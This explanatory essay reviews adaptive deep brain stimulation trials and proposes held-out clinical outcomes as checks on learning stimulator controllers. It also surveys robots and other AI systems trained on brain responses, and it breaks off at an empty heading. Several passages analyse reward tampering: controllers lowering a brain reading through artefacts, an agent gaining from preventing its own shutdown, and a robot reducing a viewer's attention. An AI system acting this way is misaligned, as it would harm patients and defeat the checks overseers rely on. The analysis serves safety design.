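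Of these standards, functioning over time fits the cases best, provided that it includes the patient's own view of their life. Under it, the self-stimulation counts as harmful, but pleasure is not ruled out altogether. However, it takes the longest to apply, so a controller that adjusts a current every few seconds could not use it directly.

### Approval that the stimulation produces

Sumner's requirement that people judge by their own values is hard to check when the treatment may change those values. Suppose a person's satisfaction with life depends on how two things are going, each scored out of 10, and on how much each matters to them:

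satisfaction = (weight of family × family score) + (weight of comfort × comfort score)

Suppose a person's family life scores 2 and their physical comfort scores 8. If family has a weight of 0.8 and comfort 0.2, their overall satisfaction, the weighted average, is 3.2. If stimulation reverses the weights, satisfaction rises to 6.8. Their family life is as bad as before, but they care much less about it. They could honestly report being more satisfied while knowing all the facts. Something similar may have happened to the woman with the pain stimulator.

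The risk depends partly on where the current goes. In the Evoke trial, after two years, patients could switch between having the loop on and off without knowing which they had. Of the 40 who took part, 32 ended up choosing to have it on. Pain relief may have improved their mood, but the electrodes were beside the spinal cord, so the current probably didn't alter their judgement directly. An electrode in the reward system acts on circuits that help determine what a person wants, so the patient's approval is weaker evidence of benefit.

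As a partial check, clinicians can ask the patient to compare the same settings twice, once with stimulation on and once with it off. If the patient prefers stimulation both times, its immediate effect on their judgement cannot fully explain the preference. If they prefer it only while it is on, the current may be producing their approval, or the illness may be returning when it is off and making them hopeless, so the disagreement alone does not show which judgement to trust.

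Switching the stimulator off briefly may not restore the patient's earlier judgement. Alagapan and colleagues report that brief pauses did their patients no apparent harm, and suspect that months of stimulation change the brain's wiring. A patient asked during a short pause may therefore still judge as a treated person would. A pause long enough to undo the treatment could bring back a dangerous depression.

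Treatment for depression is meant to change how patients judge, so that someone who used to see no future now makes plans. If a learning system is rewarded on patients' ratings, the obvious safeguard against reward-function tampering is to forbid it to change how patients judge, but that would also forbid the treatment's intended effect.

The designers would instead have to specify which changes they want. For example, they might count renewed interest in friends as recovery and indifference to mounting debts as harm. Agreeing on the list with the patient before stimulation begins would help, because the current could not yet have influenced their answers. Even then, a severely depressed patient may be unable to say what they would want if they were well.

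## What trials of adaptive stimulation measured outside the control loop

A controller that changes the current every few seconds can't base each change on how the patient does over the following weeks, but researchers can measure this in a trial. Several trials in Parkinson's disease have used stimulators that respond to a brain signal, none of which was maximising a reward, and have separately recorded how patients moved, how often they fell or how they felt.

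### ADAPT-PD

The largest of the trials, ADAPT-PD, tested Medtronic's system. Its main paper is *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), led by the Stanford neurologist Helen Bronte-Stewart. The trial enrolled 68 people already stable on continuous DBS. They spent 30 days on their usual settings, then up to 60 days while clinicians set up and adjusted the two adaptive modes, then about 30 days in each mode they could tolerate. Forty people tried the dual-threshold mode and 35 the single-threshold mode, including 30 who tried both.

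The in-loop signal was the power of a rhythm between 8 and 30 Hz. The clinical outcome was the number of "good hours" a day, meaning hours that patients recorded in their diaries as "on" without troublesome dyskinesia.

A patient counted as a success if they did not lose too many good hours on adaptive stimulation compared with continuous DBS, and a mode passed if at least half of its patients succeeded. The investigators first set the limit at a loss of one standard deviation, and later changed it to two hours a day. With this post hoc limit, 91 per cent of patients succeeded in the dual-threshold mode and 79 per cent in the single-threshold mode. A conference abstract by Bronte-Stewart gives higher figures of 95 and 92 per cent, and Parkinson's News Today's *Patients pick Medtronic adaptive DBS over traditional technology* gives 95 and 87 per cent. Both modes pass by a wide margin on any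 of these figures.

But half was an easy threshold to meet. According to the abstract, good hours rose by an average of 1.4 a day in the dual-threshold mode, with a standard deviation of 3.0. If the mode had made no difference on average, and the changes had followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, about 75 per cent of patients would still have lost less than two hours and counted as successes. Even if the average patient had lost 1.9 good hours a day, just over half would have succeeded. The 91 per cent success rate is therefore good evidence that few patients did much worse, but not that adaptive stimulation is better.

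Medtronic reports that patients had, on average, 1.3 more good hours a day in the dual-threshold mode and 0.6 more in the single-threshold mode. It treats only changes of more than an hour as clinically meaningful. Koeglsperger and colleagues count 22 patients who did better in the dual-threshold mode and 13 who did worse. In the single-threshold mode, 13 did better and 16 did worse, so the average rose even though more patients lost good hours than gained them.

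Patients did not know which adaptive mode they were using, but they did know when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation, and they filled in the diaries themselves. Hope could have influenced what they wrote. In the earlier laboratory trial by Little and colleagues, adaptive stimulation improved motor scores by 66 per cent in unblinded ratings and by 50 per cent in blinded ones. (The blinded experts worked from video and could not rate stiffness, which may explain part of the gap.)

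Everyone in ADAPT-PD also used continuous DBS first and then received weeks of extra attention from clinicians before the adaptive phase. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that reprogramming a continuous stimulator tends to bring gains of about the same size. A trial would have to give both groups the same number of programming visits to separate the effect of adaptive stimulation from the effect of reprogramming.

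The results also come from a selected group. Only 57 of the 68 patients had a strong enough signal while on medication, and 23 people dropped out before the evaluation. During set-up, Parkinson's symptoms worsened in nearly a quarter of patients and a similar share had dyskinesia, though reprogramming resolved all but one of the problems caused by stimulation. Medtronic itself writes that it cannot conclude that adaptive DBS is superior.

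Even so, 44 of the 45 patients who completed the evaluation chose to stay on an adaptive mode. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45 per cent of patients preferred adaptive stimulation although they had fewer good hours with it, and that quality-of-life scores did not change. These preferences do not show that patients moved better. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that patients may value something the diary does not record, such as steadier symptoms or a greater sense of control. Patients who had volunteered for months of programming may also have wanted the new mode to work.

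### Two smaller studies at home

Carina Oehrn and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) ran a stricter comparison, published in 2024 and summarised in HMP Global Learning Network's *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Shows Promise in Enhancing Parkinson Disease Treatment*. Four men used adaptive and continuous stimulation for about a month each, in random order and without knowing which was on. The control loop used gamma activity locked to half the stimulation frequency, a response that researchers once suspected was an artefact. The team recorded it from the subthalamic nucleus or the motor cortex, whichever suited the patient.

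With adaptive stimulation, the men spent less time with their most bothersome symptoms, their other symptoms did not get worse, and they reported a better quality of life. They were blinded, so expectation is unlikely to explain the improvement. A higher dose is a more likely explanation. *The somato-cognitive action network in parkinsonian gait dysfunction and closed-loop neuromodulation* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a review of gait research, notes that the energy delivered during waking hours went up in five of six brain hemispheres. The men may have improved because the current rose at the right moments or because they received more of it. Clinicians had already optimised the continuous settings, so a permanently higher current might well have caused side effects, but the trial did not test this.

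Busch and colleagues, in Berlin, tested Medtronic's commercial dual-threshold mode in eight patients, with beta power as the signal. One patient dropped out before programming was complete. The other seven answered short questionnaires at home during two weeks on continuous DBS and two weeks on adaptive DBS, and knew which they were receiving. Average well-being was 5.9 points on continuous DBS and 6.7 on adaptive. Movement ratings rose from 5.5 to 6.2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Average tremor and dyskinesia did not change, although dyskinesia became significantly worse in two patients.

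Adaptation may not explain all of this. The team raised one patient's stimulation frequency from 85 to 125 Hz at the same time, which improved tremor control. Patients also completed fewer of the questionnaires on adaptive DBS (50 per cent, against 59 per cent on continuous). If they tended to skip questionnaires when they felt unwell, the adaptive scores would look too good.

One patient's ratings of well-being and movement improved, but the patient returned to continuous DBS because of persistent trouble walking, including episodes of short, hurried steps. Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus can also affect mood directly, so ratings of well-being are less independent of the stimulator than a count of falls would be.

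Dyskinesia can also falsely raise the beta reading, because the movement disturbs the recording. The device then increases the current, which can make the dyskinesia worse. Four of the eight patients had periods of dyskinesia during programming even though the current was following the signal, and Busch and colleagues advise clinicians to consider this loop as a possible cause. They recommend checking the upper current limit while the patient is on medication, so that a false rise in the reading cannot do much harm.

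### Walking and falling

DBS often does less for walking than for slowness or stiffness. Some patients also have freezing of gait, in which their feet seem to stick to the floor. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published two trials of stimulators that respond to walking.

At UCSF, Louie and colleagues stimulated the internal globus pallidus and looked for a signal between 2.5 and 50 Hz, in the pallidum or the motor cortex, that showed when the opposite leg was swinging forward. One version of the controller raised the current during each swing and another lowered it. Three of the five patients studied then tried both versions and conventional DBS at home, in random order, for 8 to 10 days each. Neither the patients nor the assessors were told which was in use.

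Ruan and colleagues report that raising the current during the swing phase of walking made patients more likely to report a lower category of falls (odds ratio 4.35, p = 0.047). This result is only just significant and comes from three people. The trial also measured gait and freezing, and reported freezing did not improve across the group. A treatment can therefore seem to reduce falls without reducing freezing, and a trial that measured only one of them would miss the difference.

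*Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* (Scafa, de Seta and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team in Lausanne tried to detect whether a patient was sitting or walking. The team first recorded from the subthalamic nucleus in 35 people. As people went from sitting to standing to walking, gamma power rose and the upper part of the beta band fell, but treatment changed these patterns. A decoder trained on untreated patients scored about 67 out of 100 at telling the three activities apart, but only 38, not much better than guessing, when the same patients were on medication and stimulation. More current also lowered gamma power, so a stimulator that used gamma to detect walking would alter its own input. The team therefore trained new decoders for each treatment condition.

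Four other patients then tried the treatment. For each one, the clinicians found a current that suited walking and another that suited the remaining symptoms. The device switched between the two currents when its signal crossed a threshold.

| Patient | In-loop signal | Current while walking | Main change in walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpha activity (just below the beta range) | Lower | Right leg moved more freely |
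| 2 | Gamma | Higher | Less freezing |
| 3 | Gamma | Lower | Fewer abnormal leg postures, less freezing |
| 4 | Upper beta band | Higher | Longer steps, better endurance |

The second patient froze on all six runs of a test course with continuous DBS and on one of six with the new controller. One person did all these runs, so we can't tell from them how many other patients would benefit. Scafa and colleagues blinded patients and assessors where they could, but most of the testing took place over two days in the laboratory, and each patient used the controller outside the laboratory for only 17 to 41 minutes.

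The walking tests also favoured the new controller because clinicians had chosen its walking current to help that patient walk, while conventional DBS used a current chosen mainly for other symptoms. A continuous stimulator fixed at the walking current might have done just as well on the test course, but it would have caused problems afterwards, since the higher current worsened the second patient's speech and neck stiffness. Using the signal allowed the controller to switch between one current for walking and another for sitting.

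### The trials side by side

| Study | In-loop signal | Clinical outcome | Blinding against usual DBS | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT-PD | Rhythm at 8–30 Hz | Good hours in a diary | None | 68 enrolled, 45 evaluated | Few large losses; average gain of 1.3 hours (dual) or 0.6 hours (single) |
| UCSF, 2024 | Gamma locked to stimulation | Time with bothersome symptoms | Yes | 4 | Less time with symptoms |
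| Berlin | Beta power | Ratings at home | None | 8 | Better well-being; movement unclear |
| UCSF gait trial | Rhythm marking leg swing | Falls, freezing, gait | Yes | 3 at home | Fewer falls reported; no group benefit for freezing |
| Lausanne | Alpha, gamma or upper beta | Gait and freezing tests | Where possible | 4 | Individual improvements |

These trials show that adaptive DBS can preserve most of the benefit of continuous DBS in patients who have a usable signal and tolerate the set-up, and that some of these patients do better than on continuous DBS. They don't establish that adaptive DBS is better on average. Only two of the trials, with seven patients in total, had patients compare adaptive and conventional stimulation at home for a week or more without knowing which was on. Koeglsperger and colleagues consider superiority unproven, although they cite a meta-analysis of 19 earlier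 studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, that put the improvement in motor symptoms at about 34 per cent.

### Why the benefit does not show that lowering the signal helped

The diary results in ADAPT-PD compare two ways of delivering current, both of which can lower beta activity, so they don't prove that lowering beta activity makes patients better. To link the benefit to beta activity, researchers would at least need to know that beta activity was lower in the adaptive phase and that patients whose beta activity fell further gained more good hours. Even then, the current could have caused the drop in beta activity and the extra good hours separately.

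Comparing the two modes gives a little evidence against the idea that adaptive stimulation helps mainly by cutting short long bursts of beta activity. If it did, the fast single-threshold mode should have done better than the slow dual-threshold one. Its average gain was smaller, although the two modes did not differ significantly in how many patients met the goal.

A study from Bronte-Stewart's laboratory, described in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, used the length of beta bursts to control stimulation in people with gait problems. At 140 Hz, the adaptive version improved walking, freezing and general movement, but no more than continuous DBS did. At 60 Hz, both versions helped people who froze but neither improved general movement, so for general movement, pulse frequency mattered more than whether stimulation was adaptive.

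The researchers in the two UCSF trials and the Lausanne trial used the signal to adjust stimulation and were not trying to lower the signal itself. In Oehrn's trial, gamma activity indicated the effect of medication, and the gait controllers used their signals to detect a step or a change of activity. The second and third Lausanne patients both had gamma as their signal, but one needed more current while walking and the other needed less. A signal can be useful for deciding when to change a treatment even if changing the signal would not help the patient.

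The claim that timing matters is better supported. In Little and colleagues' laboratory trial, blinded raters scored the arm movements of eight patients tested soon after surgery. Compared with no stimulation, scores were 50 per cent better with adaptive stimulation and 31 per cent better with continuous DBS, although adaptive stimulation delivered current for less than half the time. Both conditions used the same voltage, pulse width and frequency. The trial included only short tests of the arm, so it does not establish that timing explains the results at home, where dose, programming and expectation also varied.

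To test this, Ruan and colleagues propose recording the changes in current that an adaptive stimulator makes on one day and replaying them on another, regardless of what the brain is doing. The patient receives the same amount of current at the same range of strengths, but the changes no longer match the signal. If real adaptation works better than the replay in a blinded trial, the timing must have contributed. None of the home trials made this comparison. A positive result would not show whether the patient improved because the signal fell, since well-timed current also acts on activity that the electrode does not record.

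## Clinical outcomes the optimiser never sees, used as a check

The trials of adaptive DBS judged a treatment by measuring good hours and falls. Researchers could use similar measurements to check a controller that learns. The controller's reward would come from a brain signal, and a separate clinical outcome would show whether patients were better off. That outcome is held out if nobody uses it to train, tune or select the controller. A controller that lowered the reading by producing an artefact would gain reward without giving the patient more good hours, and researchers could see this mismatch even if they didn't know which artefact was responsible.

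### The check, step by step

1. Before seeing any results, the designers write down the outcomes, the smallest change that matters, the length of follow-up and the result that would stop the controller. ADAPT-PD's investigators settled on a limit of two lost hours afterwards, so readers can't know whether they would have chosen the same limit in advance.
2. People and instruments with no connection to the controller measure the outcomes. The controller can't read the results, and nobody passes them to the engineers who adjust it.
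3. The team freezes the controller, so that it stops learning, and compares it with standard treatment. Patients try both in random order, with equal attention from clinicians and, if possible, without knowing which is on.
4. An independent group looks at the signal and the outcomes together.
5. If the signal improves and the outcomes do not, patients return to standard treatment.

| Signal | Held-out outcome | Response |
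|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | Continue and keep checking |
| Improves | No better, or worse | Return to standard treatment and investigate |
| No better | Improves | Keep the settings fixed and find out what is helping |
| No better | No better, or worse | Return to standard treatment |

For Parkinson's disease, the obvious fallback is continuous DBS, which Koeglsperger and colleagues already recommend for patients without a reliable control signal. The team should keep following patients who switch back to it. ADAPT-PD excluded people who returned to continuous DBS from its long-term follow-up, which may have made adaptive stimulation look easier to tolerate than it was.

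Each updated controller should be compared with the original standard treatment, not with the previous version. If each update reduced patients' good hours by 0.3 a day, every update would pass a rule that tolerates a loss of one hour, but ten updates would add up to a loss of three hours a day.

A failed check doesn't identify the cause. The controller may have found an artefact or suppressed harmless activity, or the current itself may do some harm. A controller that passes may still tamper sometimes. In the invented example, lowering the harmful activity by 1 and the unrelated activity by 3 reduced the symptom score from 28 to 25, so that action would pass unless standard treatment did better.

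### Choosing what to hold out

Ideally, the controller's actions affect a held-out outcome only by changing the patient's health. A second electrode beside the first can pick up the same artefact, and a motion sensor on the wrist might count dyskinesia as brisk movement. A count of falls is further removed from the electronics. The choice also depends on which signals the controller uses. Medtronic's Percept stimulator contains a motion sensor, and its readings would no longer be held out if a future controller learned from them.

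Expectation is less likely to bias raters who score videos without knowing the settings than patients who know they have a new treatment. Patients who aren't told which treatment they have may still work it out from a tingling sensation or a change in their symptoms. Researchers can ask them to guess at the end, but a correct guess may simply mean that the treatment worked.

The outcomes should cover several symptoms, because a controller can reduce slowness while making tremor worse. They should also cover medication, because a patient whose controller is failing might take extra levodopa and record as many good hours as before. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* prevented this by holding medication stable during assessments. In a longer study, the dose could itself be an outcome.

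Testing more outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team tests five independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. One solution is to name a main outcome in advance and treat an unexpected change in any other as a reason to look more closely.

Detecting rare harms takes far more patients than measuring common symptoms. If a controller seriously injures 1 patient in 100, a study needs 299 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A study of 32 patients with no injuries can't rule out a true rate of up to about 9 per cent.

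Follow-up has to last long enough to detect the slowest harm that doctors have reason to expect. Debts and damaged relationships, for example, won't appear in a questionnaire given after two weeks.

For outcomes that depend on the patient's own judgement, clinicians can repeat some questions after a period without stimulation, unless the pause could bring back severe depression or disabling Parkinson's symptoms.

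### How many patients, and how many days

Suppose the team wants to detect a gain of one good hour a day. Koeglsperger and colleagues put this near the lower end of the changes that matter to patients. For each patient, the team subtracts average good hours on standard treatment from average good hours on the new controller. If these differences have a standard deviation of 2 hours, the number of patients needed is

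n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 1² ≈ 31.4, or 32 patients

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5 per cent, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain if it is real. The formula assumes that the average difference follows a normal distribution and that the team knows the standard deviation. The team has to estimate the standard deviation, which raises the figure to about 34.

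Real patients may vary more. In ADAPT-PD's dual-threshold mode, the standard deviation was about 3 hours. With that much variation, the study would need 71 patients, more than the 68 who enrolled. With the 40 who tried that mode, it could reliably detect only gains of about 1.3 hours or more.

A trial like this gives an average, but a learning stimulator may become a different controller in each patient. The trial would then show that the learning method usually produces good controllers, without showing that one particular patient has received one. To check a single patient, the team has to compare days. Suppose good hours vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 2, and the days are independent. The averages in both conditions are uncertain, so the formula gains a factor of 2:

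days in each condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 1² ≈ 62.8, or 63 days

The two conditions together take more than four months. If neighbouring days are similar, each day adds less information. With a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring days, fading in the usual way over longer gaps, the patient would need about 117 days in each condition.

Large losses are much easier to detect than small ones. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that starting DBS or a similar device-based treatment often adds 3 to 5 good hours a day. If a controller eliminated a 3-hour benefit, about a week in each condition would be enough to detect the loss. For one patient, the check is therefore reasonably good at detecting that a controller has stopped treating the disease, but poor at detecting that it treats the disease slightly less well.

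### When to switch back

A team that waits for 63 days of results could leave a patient on a bad controller the whole time, so it also needs a stopping rule that works sooner. If the patient's usual number of good hours a day is well established, the team could switch back when the average over any week falls 2 hours below it.

A weekly average has a standard error of 2/√7, or about 0.76 hours. If the controller is harmless, the rule will still trigger by chance in about 0.4 per cent of weeks, or roughly once in five years. If the controller makes the patient lose 3 hours a day, the rule has a 91 per cent chance of detecting the loss in the first week. If the loss is 1 hour a day, the chance of detecting it in any one week is only 9 per cent.

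The team could lower the limit to catch smaller losses, but this would cause more false alarms. Switching back unnecessarily does little harm to a patient who does well on continuous DBS, so it makes sense to require less evidence to stop a new controller than to adopt it. Some events, such as an injury from a fall or thoughts of suicide, should be enough to stop the controller without any calculation.

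Repeated looks at a whole trial need a similar correction. If investigators test for a difference at five equally spaced points, using the 5 per cent threshold each time, a controller no different from standard treatment has about a 14 per cent chance of appearing significantly better or worse at least once. They can avoid this by setting a stricter threshold for each look in advance.

Stopping the agent because of a poor outcome can also make that outcome affect its reward again. If the agent loses reward whenever it is off and keeps learning after it is restarted, it gains from anything that prevents a stop, including making patients record more good hours than they had. Freezing the agent's learning during the check removes this incentive, unless someone later trains it on the record of which actions led to a stop.

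### How the check wears out

The designers can use up a held-out outcome even if the controller never sees it. Suppose they build 20 controllers that are all exactly as good as standard treatment, test each on 32 different patients and keep the one with the best result. The average gain for each has a standard error of 2/√32, or 0.354 hours. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to add

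1.87 × 0.354 ≈ 0.66 good hours a day

None of the controllers adds anything.

| Equally good controllers tested | Average apparent gain of the best | Chance that at least one looks significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 hours | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.41 hours | 12% |
| 20 | 0.66 hours | 40% |
| 100 | 0.89 hours | 92% |

The same thing happens if a team keeps adjusting a failed controller and retesting it until a version passes. The team is then optimising for good hours, even though they aren't part of the reward.

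Testing the winner on 32 new patients corrects for luck. Its expected gain returns to zero, and it has only a 2.5 per cent chance of looking significantly better. The second test has to use patients whose results played no part in choosing the winner.

The team can also decide in advance how many times it may consult the held-out results, and receive only a pass or a fail each time. If it plans 20 tests, it can set the significance threshold for each at 0.25 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The chance that at least one useless controller passes then falls from 40 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, but detecting a real gain of one hour takes 60 patients per controller instead of 32.

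Neither method helps if the outcome is biased. Suppose the 20 controllers affect movement equally but mood differently, and patients in a better mood record more good hours. If these biases have a standard deviation of 0.5 hours across the controllers, the best of the 20 will appear to add about 1.14 hours. Testing that controller in a new sample removes the part due to luck, but 0.76 hours remain because its effect on mood biases the new patients' diaries in the same way.

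The team would need a different outcome to discover this, such as a blinded rating of movement. It can keep one outcome sealed until development is finished and use it once, on new patients. If the controller fails, the team can revise it, but the team will have learned something from the result about what to fix, so the next final test will need new patients and, ideally, another unused outcome.

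### What the check can still miss

Clinical results arrive slowly. A controller that sets the current every two seconds makes about 1.3 million choices for each patient in 30 days. A monthly result can show that something is wrong with those choices, but not which of them were bad. If the controller keeps learning during the month, the result may come from a version that is no longer running, so the team has to freeze the controller for that period, although the patient then loses some of the benefit of a device that adapts as the disease changes.

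A placebo response can hide harm as well as create an apparent benefit. If hope adds half an hour of benefit to patients' diaries and the controller takes away half an hour, the diaries show no change. Blinding helps if patients can't tell the treatments apart.

Stimulation can also affect an outcome that the controller never receives. A frozen controller with no access to a mood questionnaire isn't optimised to change the answers, but its current might change them anyway. Reports from family members and blinded examiners help when the problem is the patient's judgement, though a cheerful patient may influence those reports too.

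No list of outcomes includes every harm. A study of the woman who stimulated her brain to relieve pain might have measured pain, sleep and mood and missed the sore on her finger. Open questions, such as what has changed at home since the last visit, can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a rating scale. The answers are hard to turn into a statistical stopping rule, so someone has to read them and have the authority to stop the controller.

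Withholding outcomes also leaves the optimiser with less useful training data. If Gao's team had held out the clinical measures it used to choose controllers, it would have had a cleaner check but might have tested worse controllers on its patients.

### Putting the outcome into the reward

It seems odd to hide a clinical outcome from the system that is supposed to improve it. In the invented stimulator example where the current, c, does some harm of its own, the symptom score is 10 + 3(6 − c) + c². An agent rewarded only for lowering the signal drove this score to 46. A held-out check would catch this and return the patient to standard treatment. But an agent rewarded for lowering the symptom score would choose a current of 1.5 and reach 25.75, which is better than any setting in the earlier table.

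Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest using patients' ratings as one of the signals that control adaptive DBS. They cite studies in which patients reliably guided the programming of their stimulators by marking how they felt on a scale. They class such ratings as established for measuring outcomes but only exploratory for controlling a device, because ratings are subjective, infrequent and dependent on patients continuing to provide them.

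Once a rating affects the reward, the agent can increase its reward by distorting the rating. The rating is then no longer an independent check, and designers have to hold out something else. At any stage they need only enough held-out measures to judge the current controller, so they don't need an endless series of outcomes. But each outcome they move into the reward leaves fewer for the check.

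A sensible design rewards the optimiser for improving measures that can be collected often and cheaply, such as a daily rating or a wrist sensor, and keeps slower measures that are harder to influence, such as blinded examinations, falls and medication doses, as checks. The two sets should not be vulnerable to the same distortion. If the reward uses a patient's daily rating, a monthly questionnaire from the same patient is a poor check, because stimulation that distorts one will probably distort the other.

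### What regulators require

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement would be awkward for a device that keeps learning. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow an optional predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer writes in advance and the FDA authorises with the device.

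The current guidance on these plans for devices that use AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, reissued in August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. A change within an authorised plan doesn't need a new submission. FDA guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to an FDA statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. But the statute allows the FDA to require that a plan include performance requirements for the changes and notification if the device does not work as intended.

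The December 2024 version of the guidance covers both changes made by people and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". It encourages implant manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency early. Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market at that time were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time.

The same text separates data by use. Manufacturers use training data to build a model, tuning data to compare a few trained models, and test data, which was not used in training, to estimate the finished model's performance. Test data should be independent of the other data and generally come from several sites. By these definitions, the clinical measures that Gao's team used to choose between agents were tuning data.

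Slides from a January 2025 FDA webinar give an example close to a held-out check. A manufacturer wants to retrain an imaging system to find possible cancers faster. The plan allows this only if the system's sensitivity and specificity, which measure how often it correctly identifies diseased and healthy tissue, stay above a fixed level. The slides also recommend comparing the device after each change with the original version, before any changes, and assessing the combined effect of all the changes. This guards against small losses that add up over several changes.

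The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) set out similar principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (August 2026). The document recommends acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. If a change fails them, the manufacturer should have a mechanism to stop it. The document also covers changes that differ between patients, as a learning stimulator's would. It creates no legal requirements, and not every country accepts such plans.

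These rules come close to the safeguard because they fix criteria in advance and keep test data separate, but separate test data can still measure the same outcome the controller was trained on. A manufacturer could reward a controller for lowering beta activity and test it on beta recordings from new patients. The data would be properly separated, but the test would not show whether anyone moved better. Requiring clinically meaningful criteria should prevent the worst version of this, although a clinically meaningful criterion may already have been used to train or choose the controller. If the manufacturer had chosen its controller for the best diary scores, another diary test would meet the requirement and still share the diary's biases.

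Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper on regulating devices that use generative AI. The paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. It is open for comment until 19 October 2026 and sets no requirements. A stimulator's controller need not use generative AI, but if regulators took the same approach to stimulators that learn, more of the evidence would come from routine care, where patients usually know which treatment they are receiving and there is often no comparison group.

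## AI systems that take brain measurements as reward

Researchers have begun to use brain measurements to train AI systems that are not medical devices, including robots, language models and music generators. In some, the brain response reflects a person's judgment of the AI's work. For example, a person watches a robot arm move a block, and the robot loses reward when the person's brain responds as it would to a mistake. In others, the response is the effect the AI is meant to produce, as when a music generator earns reward for calming its listeners.

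### Verdict or intended effect

An AI that can act on a person has two ways to change the brain response:

- action → quality of the work → brain response → reward
- action → state of the person → brain response → reward

When the response is a verdict, the designers want only the route through the quality of the work. Suppose a viewer's reaction follows the invented rule

reaction = attention × size of the mistake

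and the robot's reward is minus the reaction. With attention at 1 and a mistake of size 8, the reward is −8. A robot that learns to make mistakes half as large earns −4. So does a robot that goes on making the same mistakes while the viewer's attention falls to 0.5. The quality of the work is the task-relevant feature, in Everitt and colleagues' term, so the robot tampers with its input if it drives attention below the range its designers allowed for. This is true even if the sensor records the brain accurately.

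When an AI system is meant to change a person's state, it can legitimately earn reward by doing so. As in therapy, its designers then have to ask whether the person's state changed or only the reading, and whether the change is good for the person. Making someone drowsy may be a success for a sleep aid, but it is tampering if that person is supposed to be judging the AI's work.

### Robots trained on brain responses

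Engineers who train AI systems on people's judgements usually ask for them, for instance by having people choose the better of two answers. This takes time and effort, and it excludes people who can't easily speak or move. Several teams hope to read these judgements from brain activity instead.

NEURO-LOOP, a project at Tufts University, uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines infrared light through the forehead to track blood flow in the front of the brain. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people while they watched or controlled an agent in three simulated tasks: moving a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft and playing Flappy Bird. When people were only watching, the software made the agent start failing at random moments. The team then trained programs called decoders to estimate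 from blood flow how well the agent was doing. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 67 per cent for two levels of performance and 46 per cent for three, compared with 50 and 33 per cent for guessing.

These scores come from people whose other recordings were used to train the decoder. For people whose data was not used in training, the two-level scores were between 44 and 54 per cent, about the same as guessing. Calibrating the decoder with a fifth of a new person's data raised them only to between 52 and 57 per cent. The team also cut the recordings into windows that overlapped by several seconds. If they split these windows at random between training and testing, the decoder would have been trained on near-copies of the test data, which would have inflated the higher scores.

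It is also unclear what the decoders detected. In the robot task, the worst failures were jerky movements and dropped blocks, while milder failures were smooth movements to the wrong place. A decoder could detect many of the worst failures just from the brain's reaction to sudden movement. An agent trained on such a decoder might learn to move the block smoothly to the wrong place.

The 2025 study trained decoders but no agent. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm. Adding the decoder's output to the reward made little or no difference. Learning was faster when the team added the output to the agent's estimates of how much total reward each action would bring. This gain shrank when they deliberately corrupted the output, so it probably came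 from the decoder. But the decoder had learned to predict how close the arm's actions were to those of near-optimal programs, and the team assumed that viewers would judge the arm the same way. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a robot can learn what a particular person wants.

Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used error-related potentials, which are brief EEG responses that occur when someone notices a mistake. A simulated arm had to carry a can past several obstacles. Part of its reward was

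1 − p

where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the viewer noticed an error. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts. An arm with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 54 per cent, and one rewarded only for finishing the task and penalised for collisions never succeeded.

Kim replayed brain recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment. None of them had been responding to the simulated arm, so the simulation had to link their recorded responses to the arm's actions. With live viewers, a reward of 1 − p would be highest when they noticed no error, whether the arm worked well or made mistakes they missed. The arm learned best when the brain-based part of the reward had the largest weight Kim tested, but a larger weight would also give an agent more to gain from distorting that part.

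Another approach trains a model to predict brain responses, then uses its predictions in the reward instead of live recordings. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) uses EEG recordings from 20 people in a driving simulator to train a neural network to predict, from the road scene, how strongly a brain would respond to a sudden change. The researchers added this prediction to a self-driving agent's reward, and the agent became better at avoiding collisions.

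### Language models trained on readers' brains

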